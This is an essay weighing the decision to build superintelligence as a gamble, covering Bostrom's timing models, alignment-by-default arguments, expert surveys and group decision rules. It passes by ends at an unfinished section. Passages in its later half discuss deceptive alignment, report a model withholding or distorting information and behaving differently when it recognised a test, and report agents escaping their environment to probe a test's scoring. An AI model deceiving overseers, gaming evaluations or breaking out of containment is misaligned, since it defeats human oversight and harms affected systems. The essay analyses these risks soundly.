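Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what the person-affecting view implies about when to build superintelligence. He objects to comparing building it to Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, while people who refuse superintelligence still die of heart disease, cancer and old age. He says one could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, in answer to the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book in favour of a global ban, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

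He compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a risk of death that is small on any one day but adds up. The operation might kill them immediately, or it might give them many more years in better health. Waiting might be better if a more skilful surgeon will soon be available. The analogy therefore supports having the operation at some point, but the right date depends on how fast surgery is improving and how fast the patient is getting worse.

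### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom's simplest model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence immediately or never. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

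(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

To include the quality of life, let m₀ be the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and m₁ the yearly risk after a successful launch. Let q₀ and q₁ be the value of a year of life in each case. Launching is then better than never launching when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

The table gives the highest acceptable risk for three life expectancies. Bostrom calculates the rows for 60 and 1,400 years, and the row for 80 follows from the same formula.

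| Life expectancy after success | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 67% | 93% |
| 80 years | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

If people have 40 years left to live, and success would double that without improving their quality of life, the gamble is symmetric because they could gain or lose 40 years. If success would instead give them 1,400 years, the possible gain is 34 times the possible loss, and a 3% chance of success is enough to make the gamble worth taking.

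Bostrom's case therefore doesn't need equal stakes or a better-than-even chance, which makes it stronger in that respect than Noosphere89's argument. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone could accept it. But it is narrower, because it applies only to people who leave future generations out of the calculation, and it depends on superintelligence greatly extending the lives of people now alive. Jones also found that longer life justifies far more risk than extra wealth does, though the planner in his model counts people not yet born.

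The 97% limit applies to the chance that AI kills everyone. Bostrom thinks some people might well survive an AI takeover, so the tolerable chance of misaligned superintelligence could be higher than 97%.

Some commenters on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* thought the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary. Bostrom agreed that it was somewhat arbitrary and said he had picked it to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. Another commenter doubted that everyone would benefit. If only one person in ten received the longer life and everyone else still had 40 years, average life expectancy after success would be 176 years and the highest acceptable risk would fall to 77%. If only one in a hundred received it, the highest acceptable risk would be 25%.

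### How long to wait for safer AI

Bostrom's second model lets people choose a launch date. Before the launch, 2.5% of people die each year, which matches an average of 40 remaining years. The risk that the launch kills everyone starts at some level and falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances. Let r be the rate of that fall, which is about 0.105 when the risk drops by 10% a year. Life expectancy is highest if people launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

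(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If progress cuts the risk by 10% a year, this threshold is about 19%. Near that level, at a risk of 20%, waiting a year lowers the risk to 18% and so raises the chance of a successful launch from 80% to 82%. The 2.5% chance of dying during the year roughly cancels this relative gain of 2.5%.

This is nearly the same as Binder's rule for when to stop waiting, except that Binder counted only dangers that could end humanity. If those carry a yearly risk of 0.1% and the risk from AI starts at 30% and falls by 10% a year, people should wait more than 30 years. Counting ordinary deaths too, as Bostrom does, reduces the wait to about four and a half years.

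The table gives Bostrom's best delays for different starting risks, with one correction. Bostrom's own table lists 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, but a commenter who reran the model found that this was a misprint.

| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
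| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Very slow and very fast progress in safety research both favour an early launch. If a 50% risk falls by only 1% a year, waiting a year lowers it by half a percentage point, while 2.5% of people die in that time. If it falls by 90% a year, less than two years of work removes almost all the danger, so there is little reason to wait longer. The longest waits are justified at rates in between, when research is fast enough to be worth waiting for but still takes a long time.

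Even a gamble that easily passes the 97% test may be worth postponing. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, launching immediately gives people a life expectancy of 700 years, compared with 40 without a launch. Waiting 9.4 years raises it to about 910 years. Only 79% of people survive the wait, but the launch then has an 81% chance of success, so each person's chance of reaching the long life rises from 50% to 64%.

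The model probably makes short delays look more harmful than they are. A yearly death rate of 2.5% would mean 200 million deaths a year, but the actual number is about 62 million. Most people alive today are young or middle-aged and have decades left to live, so they can wait. If we use the actual rate of about 0.8% in Bostrom's formula, with progress of 10% a year, people should launch when the risk reaches about 6% instead of 19%. Starting from a 20% risk, they should wait about 11 years instead of eight months. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, which would shorten this wait a little, but it would still be much longer than eight months. The reason for the longer wait has nothing to do with future generations.

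### Impatience, better lives and caution

The 97% figure is calculated by valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. Bostrom's later models relax this and other assumptions one at a time, keeping the earlier changes. The table shows how the best delay changes at each step.

| Assumption added | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
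|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 9.4 years | No delay |
| Future years count 3% less for each year of distance | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29 years |
| Life after success is twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years | No delay |
| Further years of life add less and less utility | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

If the choice is between launching now and never, discounting at 3% a year lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 44%. At that rate, a life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18 years in today's terms, and one of 1,400 years only about 33. Someone who discounts at this rate and expects a longer life but not a better one therefore needs a 56% chance of success, which is more than a symmetric gamble requires.

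If life after success would also be twice as good, the limit rises further, to 72%. A higher discount rate can then make it better to launch earlier, because waiting postpones the better life. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 7.7 years at a discount rate of 1.5% and 5.7 years at 5%.

Even an infinitely good future doesn't always justify launching immediately. The better that future would be, the more people care about reaching it, and that may require waiting until the launch is safer. In the same example, with a 3% discount rate, the best delay is at least about 3.6 years, however good life after success would be.

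Bostrom also allows for people who value extra years less when they already expect many. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. The possible gain and loss in years are equal, and people may well still refuse if the prize includes an extra $10,000. His utility function has the same form as Jones's, but γ now measures how quickly the value of further years of life declines, rather than the value of further consumption. Bostrom sets γ at 0.26, based on research in health economics. At that value, someone would risk all their remaining years to double them only if the chance of success were at least 60%.

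This much caution lengthens the delays but doesn't change the general pattern. Such caution is fairly mild, though. The formula can't represent someone much more cautious, because when γ is 1 or above, immediate death has a utility of minus infinity and no risk of it is ever worth taking.

### Who gains from an early launch

The best launch date on the person-affecting view depends on how long a person expects to live and how good their life is. In Bostrom's basic model, with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, someone who expects to live another ten years should want to wait about four months, while someone who expects another 60 years should want to wait nearly 13 years. People who are poor or miserable also have less to lose than people with comfortable lives.

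Many ethicists think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because sick and elderly people can't wait for better odds. People in poor countries also have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though they are younger, because the difference in life expectancy outweighs the difference in age.

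An 80-year-old has already had a long life and a 20-year-old has not, but Bostrom finds this a poor reason to favour the young. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have the stronger claim just because they have lived for less time.

A related view is that a life is complete after about 70 years, and further years add little. If that is right, the young have much more to lose from a failed launch than the old have to gain from a successful one, and people should wait much longer. A successful launch would have to justify the risk mainly by making life better. For example, if it made life twice as good without making it longer, the highest acceptable risk would be 50%.

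Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it today. Even now, very old people often want to live longer. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. But this finding is about one more year at around age 80, so it is weak evidence about the value of a thousandth year.

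### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Until superintelligence is technically possible, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once a superintelligent system is ready to deploy, they can test it directly and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects a burst of rapid progress then, followed by diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems.

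In one of his scenarios, the capability is five years away, and until it arrives the risk falls by 5% a year. The risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the following year, 5% for five more years and 2% after that. Pausing for 1.3 years once the capability arrives roughly halves the risk, a reduction that would take more than 12 years at the earlier rate. The best length for the pause is about nine months if the risk starts at 20%, 1.3 years if it starts at 50% and five years if it starts at 95%.

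If people could also make the capability arrive sooner, Bostrom finds that they often should. In the same scenario, with a starting risk of 20% or 50%, they would do best to skip the five years altogether and still pause for 1.3 years. With a starting risk of 50%, this means accepting an extinction risk of 26% at launch instead of 20% so that the benefits arrive five years earlier. With a starting risk of 80%, they shouldn't speed up at all.

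Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly but pause before launching. This is the closest he comes to Noosphere89's conclusion that capabilities work is good, but his advice depends on the pause. Without it, the risk in this example would be 50% rather than 26%. Competition would make developers more likely to race and less likely to pause. Anyone who uses Bostrom's model to defend capabilities work should therefore explain who will pause and why their rivals won't overtake them.

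A pause also gives people time to run safety tests. Bostrom models a case in which nobody knows whether the starting risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. Researchers run a test each time they have lowered the risk by another fifth, and the system fails it with a probability equal to its current risk. People do better if they launch soon after good results and wait after bad ones than if they choose a date in advance. In one scenario, testing doubles the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another, testing shortens the pause by two years and slightly raises the risk.

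Bostrom doesn't think his models settle what governments should do, because a badly designed pause could do harm. It might come too early, push research into secret military projects or become permanent. If computer hardware kept improving during the pause, AI might advance dangerously fast when it ended. He would prefer a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, because that kind of pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. One commenter objected that several of his examples are pauses that failed, and that a proper pause would also stop progress in hardware and algorithms. The objection seems fair, but someone deciding whether to campaign for a pause has to consider the chance of getting a bad one.

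The mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads Bostrom as arguing for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, Haggstrom has fewer years left than the average person, so Bostrom's model implies that he should want an earlier launch than most people, but he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

### Longer lives without superintelligence

Several commenters thought Bostrom had neglected other ways to live longer. Suppose there is a 20% chance that ordinary medicine will give people now alive the same 1,400 years without superintelligence. Declining the gamble then gives them an expected 0.2 × 1,400 + 0.8 × 40 = 312 years, and the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 78%. If the chance is 50%, the limit is 49%.

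Bostrom does consider falling death rates. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, since most people could then expect to live that long. In the scenario with a capability five years away, he supposes that the death rate drops to its post-launch level as soon as the capability arrives. The best pause then grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years with a starting risk of 50%, and is 22 years with a starting risk of 80% and a lower discount rate.

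One commenter complained that Bostrom works out what a medical breakthrough would imply but never estimates how likely one is. Bostrom gave no estimate in his reply, but agreed that advances in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer. He said technical progress has been slow so far. Weaker AI might speed it up, which he considers another reason to pause as late as possible.

Commenters also suggested cryonics, preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Bostrom thinks there is at least a decent chance that current methods preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone signs up. Those who do have less reason to hurry, because dying during a delay might not be final. People who think AI is their only hope of a longer life should be willing to spend heavily on research into alternatives, because even a modest chance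 of success would let them wait for safer AI.

### People who don't yet exist

Bostrom leaves future generations out on purpose. He told commenters that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct by itself, but that it could be part of a more plausible view. He had planned a similar analysis from the impersonal view but set it aside because the paper was already long. The result could be very different on that view, since he argued in earlier work on astronomical waste that a one-percentage-point reduction in risk would justify a delay of millions of years.

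One critic thought the conclusion followed trivially from the assumption that people should stake humanity's future on longer lives for those now alive. If only AI can provide those longer lives, then people should build it. The critic also argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on faint hopes of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Anyone who is glad they didn't take that gamble has a reason to doubt the rule.

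The critic's other test case was a world where everyone becomes infertile but otherwise lives happily until they die. Most politicians would call this a catastrophe. On the strict person-affecting view, the disappearance of humanity would be bad only because of the losses felt by people already alive. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on the distant future. That seems true, but it shows only that governments give future people less weight, whereas the models in his paper give them none.

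There is also a serious case for the person-affecting view. One commenter pointed out that if each of 10²³ possible future people counts even a little, the eight billion people now alive make up a negligible part of the total. A tiny improvement in humanity's odds of survival would then justify letting a billion of them die, which many people find just as hard to accept as indifference to extinction.

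A compromise between the two views can greatly lengthen the best delay. A commenter reran Bostrom's basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would drop from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. Near the best date for present people, waiting somewhat longer lowers their life expectancy only a little but removes much of the danger to everyone who might come later. Bostrom's short delays are therefore a poor guide for anyone who gives future people even modest weight.

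### What living people want besides long lives

People now alive also care about things other than how long and how well they live. The commenter Jan Kulveit mentioned wanting their children to be happy, wanting the world not to end and wanting to live in a world they understand. A patient can consider such wishes when deciding whether to have surgery, but Bostrom's calculation leaves most of them out.

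Bostrom replied that concern for relatives can favor either a later or an earlier launch. A grandmother might accept a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have time to wait, while they might want an earlier one for her sake. But this reply doesn't address the wish for humanity to survive. Someone who dies an ordinary death can take comfort that their family and the projects they cared about will continue, and extinction would end those too. Dying in an extinction can therefore be worse for a person, by their own standards, than dying an ordinary death at the same age. In the model, both are the same loss of years, and a 10% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of one person in ten.

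To include this, let failure be worth −B years instead of 0. The highest acceptable risk in the choice between launching now and never is then

1,360 / (1,400 + B).

Someone who thinks the end of humanity would be as bad as losing 100 years of their own life should accept a risk of up to 91%. The limit falls to 50% only if they think humanity's end would be as bad as losing 1,320 years. Concern for humanity's survival therefore has to be very strong to overturn the simple model's conclusion, although a much weaker concern would lengthen the best delay.

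The same formula covers outcomes worse than death. One commenter worried that a small group might control superintelligence and use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure always meant 1,400 years of life, each as bad as a year after success would be good, B would be 1,400 and the highest acceptable risk would be 49%. A doctor can tell a patient who declines surgery for fear of dying that they will die soon anyway, but that wouldn't address a fear of being kept alive in misery.

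## Where a better-than-even probability comes from

The break-even formulas give only the odds that a gamble on AI needs, so its actual odds have to be estimated separately. In *A case for capabilities work on AI as net positive*, Noosphere89 based the 50–70% chance of alignment by default on two ideas about how AI systems learn: that deceptive alignment is unlikely, and that capable AI systems will think in roughly the same concepts as people.

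A deceptively aligned AI has goals of its own and behaves well in training only so that it can pursue them later. This danger once accounted for about 30–60% of Noosphere89's probability, until a series of posts, one of which puts the chance of deceptive alignment below 1%, changed their mind. A commenter summarised the reasoning. If a model learns how the world works before developers train it to behave well, it already has a concept of what they want, and rewarding it will probably teach it to aim for that. A model also has no reason to deceive anyone unless it has long-term goals, and training that rewards one short task at a time doesn't obviously produce them. The commenter accepted both points but expected more advanced systems to have long-term goals anyway.

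The idea about shared concepts, called the natural abstractions hypothesis, holds that a short summary captures most of what matters about a physical system from a distance, that people think in terms of such summaries, and that many kinds of mind would arrive at the same ones. If so, developers could train an AI to be honest and expect it to learn the same concept of honesty that they have. One commenter cited KataGo as a counterexample, since the program plays Go at a superhuman level but misjudges whether certain groups of stones are safe. Noosphere89 conceded that this was a reason to be less optimistic, but argued that developers can find and fix such mistakes as long as the AI isn't hiding them.

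Another commenter pointed out that two chess players can understand the board the same way and still want opposite results. An AI that knows exactly what people dislike doesn't have to dislike it too, and the knowledge would help it avoid getting caught doing it.

Noosphere89 said that if the natural abstractions hypothesis failed, the estimate would fall by at least 20–30%. If that means percentage points, the range drops to 20–50%, none of which is above one half. The later edit to the post calls the original figures overconfident but doesn't replace them.

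Noosphere89's 50–70% is also only the chance that AI is aligned by default, and the overall chance of success is higher. The post puts the total risk from AI at no more than 10%, so people must usually be able to align AI through deliberate work when it isn't aligned by default. That work has to succeed in at least two-thirds of the remaining cases if the chance of alignment by default is 70%, and in at least four-fifths if it is 50%. Even this optimistic forecast therefore relies heavily on safety research, which has less time to succeed if capabilities advance faster.

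### What developers have seen since

In 2025 OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research measured how often AI models deliberately withheld or distorted information that mattered to a task. One OpenAI model, o3, did so in 13% of tests. Special training reduced this to 0.4%, but the model also became more likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may explain some of the improvement. The result is fairly encouraging about whether developers can align AI if they work at it, but it is evidence against AI being aligned by default.

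A more serious failure followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development. The evaluator METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. They did damage without the patient deception that Noosphere89 had in mind in 2023, so ruling out deceptive alignment removes less of the danger than Noosphere89 assumed.

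Current models have a detailed grasp of human concepts, as the natural abstractions hypothesis predicts. But a model that can explain why breaking into a company's computers is wrong may still break into them, as the commenter with the chess example would expect.

Today's AI systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Scribner (2026) cites in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Developers can therefore still learn from their failures, as Noosphere89 hoped. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, nevertheless thinks a real loss of control is entirely possible unless people act to prevent it. This evidence doesn't give a precise probability, but alignment without special effort looks less likely than it did in early 2023, because developers keep finding that they need it.

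### What AI researchers expect

Surveys provide a broader check than one person's reasoning. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). They asked the researchers to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good", such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as extinction.

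About 68% of the researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Across all the researchers, the median probability was 10% for extremely good outcomes and 5% for extremely bad ones.

An optimist who gives those two median answers can easily be describing a bad gamble. In the table, the future without AI is worth 100 and extinction 0. The other values, and the probabilities in the middle three rows, are invented.

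| Outcome | Probability | Change in value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | +20 | +2.0 |
| On balance good | 50% | +4 | +2.0 |
| Neutral | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| On balance bad | 15% | −4 | −0.6 |
| Extinction | 5% | −100 | −5.0 |
| Total | | | −1.6 |

A good outcome is three times as likely as a bad one, so the chance of a gain is 75% if we leave out the neutral cases, and this person passes the 50% test. But the average loss is 4.2 times the average gain, so the gamble is worthwhile only if the chance of a gain is above 81%. With this person's probabilities, the extremely good future would have to add more than 36, instead of 20, to make the gamble worthwhile. Grace and colleagues didn't ask how much better or worse each outcome would be, so we can't tell from their results how many of the optimists are describing a good bet.

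About 35% of the researchers said that slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 27% chose the current pace and 39% a faster one. Far fewer researchers favoured faster progress than expected AI to turn out well.

#### Criticism of the survey

Some AI researchers think the questions encouraged alarm. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that some were based on the assumption that someone will build machines that can outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven, who took part and later regretted it, complained that the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

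In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who led the survey, answers many of the criticisms of it. Her team invited about 20,000 researchers, and 15% responded. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit partway in protest. Researchers who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate as everyone else, a 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment.

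This is a good answer to the objection that worried people skewed the result, but it also means the 5% figure comes partly from people who had barely considered the question. Grace accepts that the forecasts are unreliable and that many respondents may have been imagining disasters other than literal extinction.

The answers also depend on the wording. When Grace and colleagues asked about the effects of machines that outperform people at every task, the average probability of an extremely bad outcome was 9%. When they asked 1,321 of the same researchers for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment, the average was 16.2%, as Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. It's hard to see why the second figure should be so much higher. The researchers also gave machines an even chance of outperforming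 people at all tasks by 2047, but an even chance of being able to take over all occupations only by 2116.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They avoided asking for numerical forecasts because they think such questions hide researchers' uncertainty and the variety of their concerns. Of those surveyed, 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal and 9% thought the risks were greater (Tech Brew, 2025). Asking researchers to weigh benefits against risks is closer to judging a gamble by its average than asking whether good outcomes are more likely, and a smaller majority answered it favourably.

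Only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. That is compatible with a 5% estimate of extinction, since people can worry most about something more likely or more immediate. This survey's sample may also be less representative. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The answers they analysed came from about 4% of the people they invited.

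### Estimates from 2026

Both surveys predate the recent advances in AI agents, and later estimates from well-known figures are often higher than 5%. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Scribner collects several other estimates, some of which cover the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control as well as extinction.

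| Person | Estimated chance of catastrophe | Highest ratio of loss to gain that would justify the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | Less than 9 |
| Neel Nanda | At least 10% | 9 or less |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | 4–9 |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | 3–9 |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | About 4 |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99% | 0.0001 |

Everyone in the table except Yampolskiy could consistently think AI is more likely to go well than badly, so the 50% test hardly distinguishes their views from Noosphere89's. Some of them still consider the danger alarming, which makes sense if extinction would be a much larger loss than success would be a gain. Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, says that anyone who offers such a probability is "just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, another pioneer, gives no number but considers an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear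 one.

Large language models' answers to the extinction question vary far less than human researchers' answers. Kauk put the question to 241 models and got a median of 10%, with nine in ten answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. Nine in ten of the human researchers' answers fell between 0% and 70%. The similarity of the models' answers adds little evidence, since the models were trained on much of the same writing, including published surveys.

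Some newer studies cover milder disasters. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts answered three rounds of questions in late 2025 and rated 24 risks. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if current practices continue. But a catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, and humanity would survive either.

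Others come closer to asking whether the gamble is acceptable. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that a majority of its national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for global AI leadership. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, 35% preferred a slower pace, but the questions differed, so the gap may not reflect a change in opinion.

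The speed of AI progress may change the odds of success. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, expert forecasts imply that a deadly global catastrophe involving AI is five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. Both optimists and pessimists thought faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. If they are right, someone who speeds up AI lowers the probability of success, so they can't treat today's probability as fixed.

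### When the probability is itself uncertain

Suppose a gamble gains or loses 1, and its chance of success is equally likely to be 40% or 80%. Its expected value is −0.2 in the first case and +0.6 in the second, which averages to +0.2, the same as for a gamble with a known 60% chance of success. Someone who maximises expected utility and faces a single choice therefore needs to know only the average of the probabilities they consider possible, however far apart those are.

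The spread matters if they can learn more before choosing or if they gamble repeatedly. In this example, the chance of winning twice in a row is 40%, not 36%, because if the first gamble succeeds, the second probably has good odds too.

For a single choice, admitting overconfidence doesn't have to change the decision. If Noosphere89 widened the range from 50–70% to 40–80%, its midpoint would still be 60%. The case for the gamble weakens only if the range widens more downward than upward. A range of 30–70%, for example, has a midpoint of 50%, which gives the gamble an expected value of zero.

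Averaging also gives a lot of weight to people with extreme views. The researchers' median estimate of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. In Jones's model with γ at 2, a risk of up to 7.1% is worth taking for infinite consumption, so the gamble is worth taking at the median estimate but not at the mean. Someone who trusts all the researchers equally has a reason to use the mean, while someone who thinks the highest answers are careless might prefer the median.

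#### Aversion to ambiguity

Many people would rather bet on known odds than on unknown ones. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 balls in an unknown mix of red and black. People tend to prefer the first urn whether the prize is for drawing red or for drawing black. No single probability for the second urn explains both choices, because red and black can't both have a less than even chance.

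The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that allows this preference. The chooser keeps a range of probabilities and judges each option by the probability least favourable to it. Under Truman Bewley's alternative rule, the chooser ranks one option above another only if it is better under every probability in the range. The table applies these rules to a symmetric gamble.

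| Range for the chance of success | Average of the range | Least favourable probability | Agreement across the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55–65% | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 50–70% | Accept | Indifferent | Accepting is never worse |
| 40–80% | Accept | Refuse | No verdict |

The widest range has the same midpoint as the others but leads to three different answers. The person with no verdict rejects completeness, the von Neumann–Morgenstern condition that a chooser can rank any two options. Bewley suggested that such people stay with the status quo, but for AI that could mean either a world without superintelligence or the present race to build it.

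Dislike of ambiguity doesn't always favour caution either. Suppose AI has a 40–80% chance of leading to a future worth 200, and otherwise causes extinction, which is worth 0. The gamble's lowest expected value is then 80. If the future without AI is worth a certain 100, declining the gamble is better under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, which compares options by their lowest expected value. But if humanity without AI has only a 70–95% chance of surviving to enjoy that future, the lowest expected value of declining is 70, and the gamble is better under the same rule.

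These rules also need a way to decide which probabilities belong in the range. If the range includes every expert's estimate, Yampolskiy's 99.99% alone is enough to reject almost any gamble on AI. If it leaves out estimates that seem unreasonable, the verdict depends on someone's judgement of what is reasonable, so using a range doesn't avoid the difficulty of choosing a single probability.

### Many actors, each with an estimate

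Even a careful estimate can lead to a bad decision when several people could each take the gamble on their own. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If a project goes ahead whenever one actor thinks it worthwhile, the most optimistic actor decides for the group, and the most optimistic estimate is usually too high. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who overestimated the prize the most.

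Suppose a gamble is harmful on average, and five independent actors each have a 20% chance of wrongly judging it favourable. The chance that all five judge it correctly is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 67%. With ten actors it is 89%. Even if each actor's chance of error falls to 5%, there is still a 40% chance that at least one of the ten goes ahead.

Nobody in this example is selfish or reckless, so the curse is a different problem from a race in which rivals go ahead because they want to be first. The curse depends on the actors making their mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same evidence and always make the same mistake, the chance of a harmful launch is only 20%. AI companies read much of the same research, so their errors probably overlap. But people who think AI is too dangerous to build are less likely to work at these companies, which makes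 the builders more optimistic than the field as a whole.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that the actors share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, to make one person's mistake easier to catch. If they can't communicate, each can allow for the unilateralist's curse when interpreting their own judgement. An actor's decision makes a difference only if nobody else goes ahead, so each should ask what it would imply if all the others had decided against acting.

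This correction can be very large. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to be good or bad, and each of the five actors judges it correctly 80% of the time. An actor who judges it favourable would, on their own evidence, give it an 80% chance of being good. If the other four have each examined it and judged it unfavourable, that chance falls to about 1.5%. The correction would be much smaller if the others had held back because they lacked the money or the technology.

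Another remedy is for each actor to defer to the group, for example by following a majority vote or letting an institution decide for everyone. The table compares three rules for the same five actors.

| Rule for going ahead | Chance that a harmful gamble goes ahead | Chance that a beneficial gamble goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one actor is enough | 67% | 99.97% |
| A majority must agree | 6% | 94% |
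| All five must agree | 0.03% | 33% |

A majority vote prevents most of the harmful gambles and still allows most of the beneficial ones. If everyone must agree, a single pessimist can block a good project. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a reason to decide together, and it supports caution mainly where any one actor can go ahead alone.

A vote among AI companies would work only if the companies that lost it could be held back. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, points out that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research across companies and countries. Until such tools exist, a company that distrusts its own optimism can hold back, but it can't stop a more optimistic one from going ahead.

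## Taking the gamble on behalf of everyone else

A heart patient who agrees to bypass surgery accepts its risks in exchange for its benefits. If the patient refuses, the surgeon must not operate, even if the odds are excellent and the patient is making a mistake. Nick Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to this kind of surgery, but a developer who launches it exposes eight billion people to the risks, including those who would refuse.

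Nobody could ask everyone for permission, and a rule that gave each person a veto would have blocked most power stations and airports. People haven't agreed to wait for AI either, although some will die during the wait from diseases it might have cured. Someone who thinks failing to prevent a death is as bad as causing one will conclude that the lack of consent counts equally against launching and against waiting. Most people disagree. They would blame a surgeon who operated against a patient's wishes and killed them far more than a surgeon who respected the patient's refusal and let them die.

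### Certain deaths and a shared chance of death

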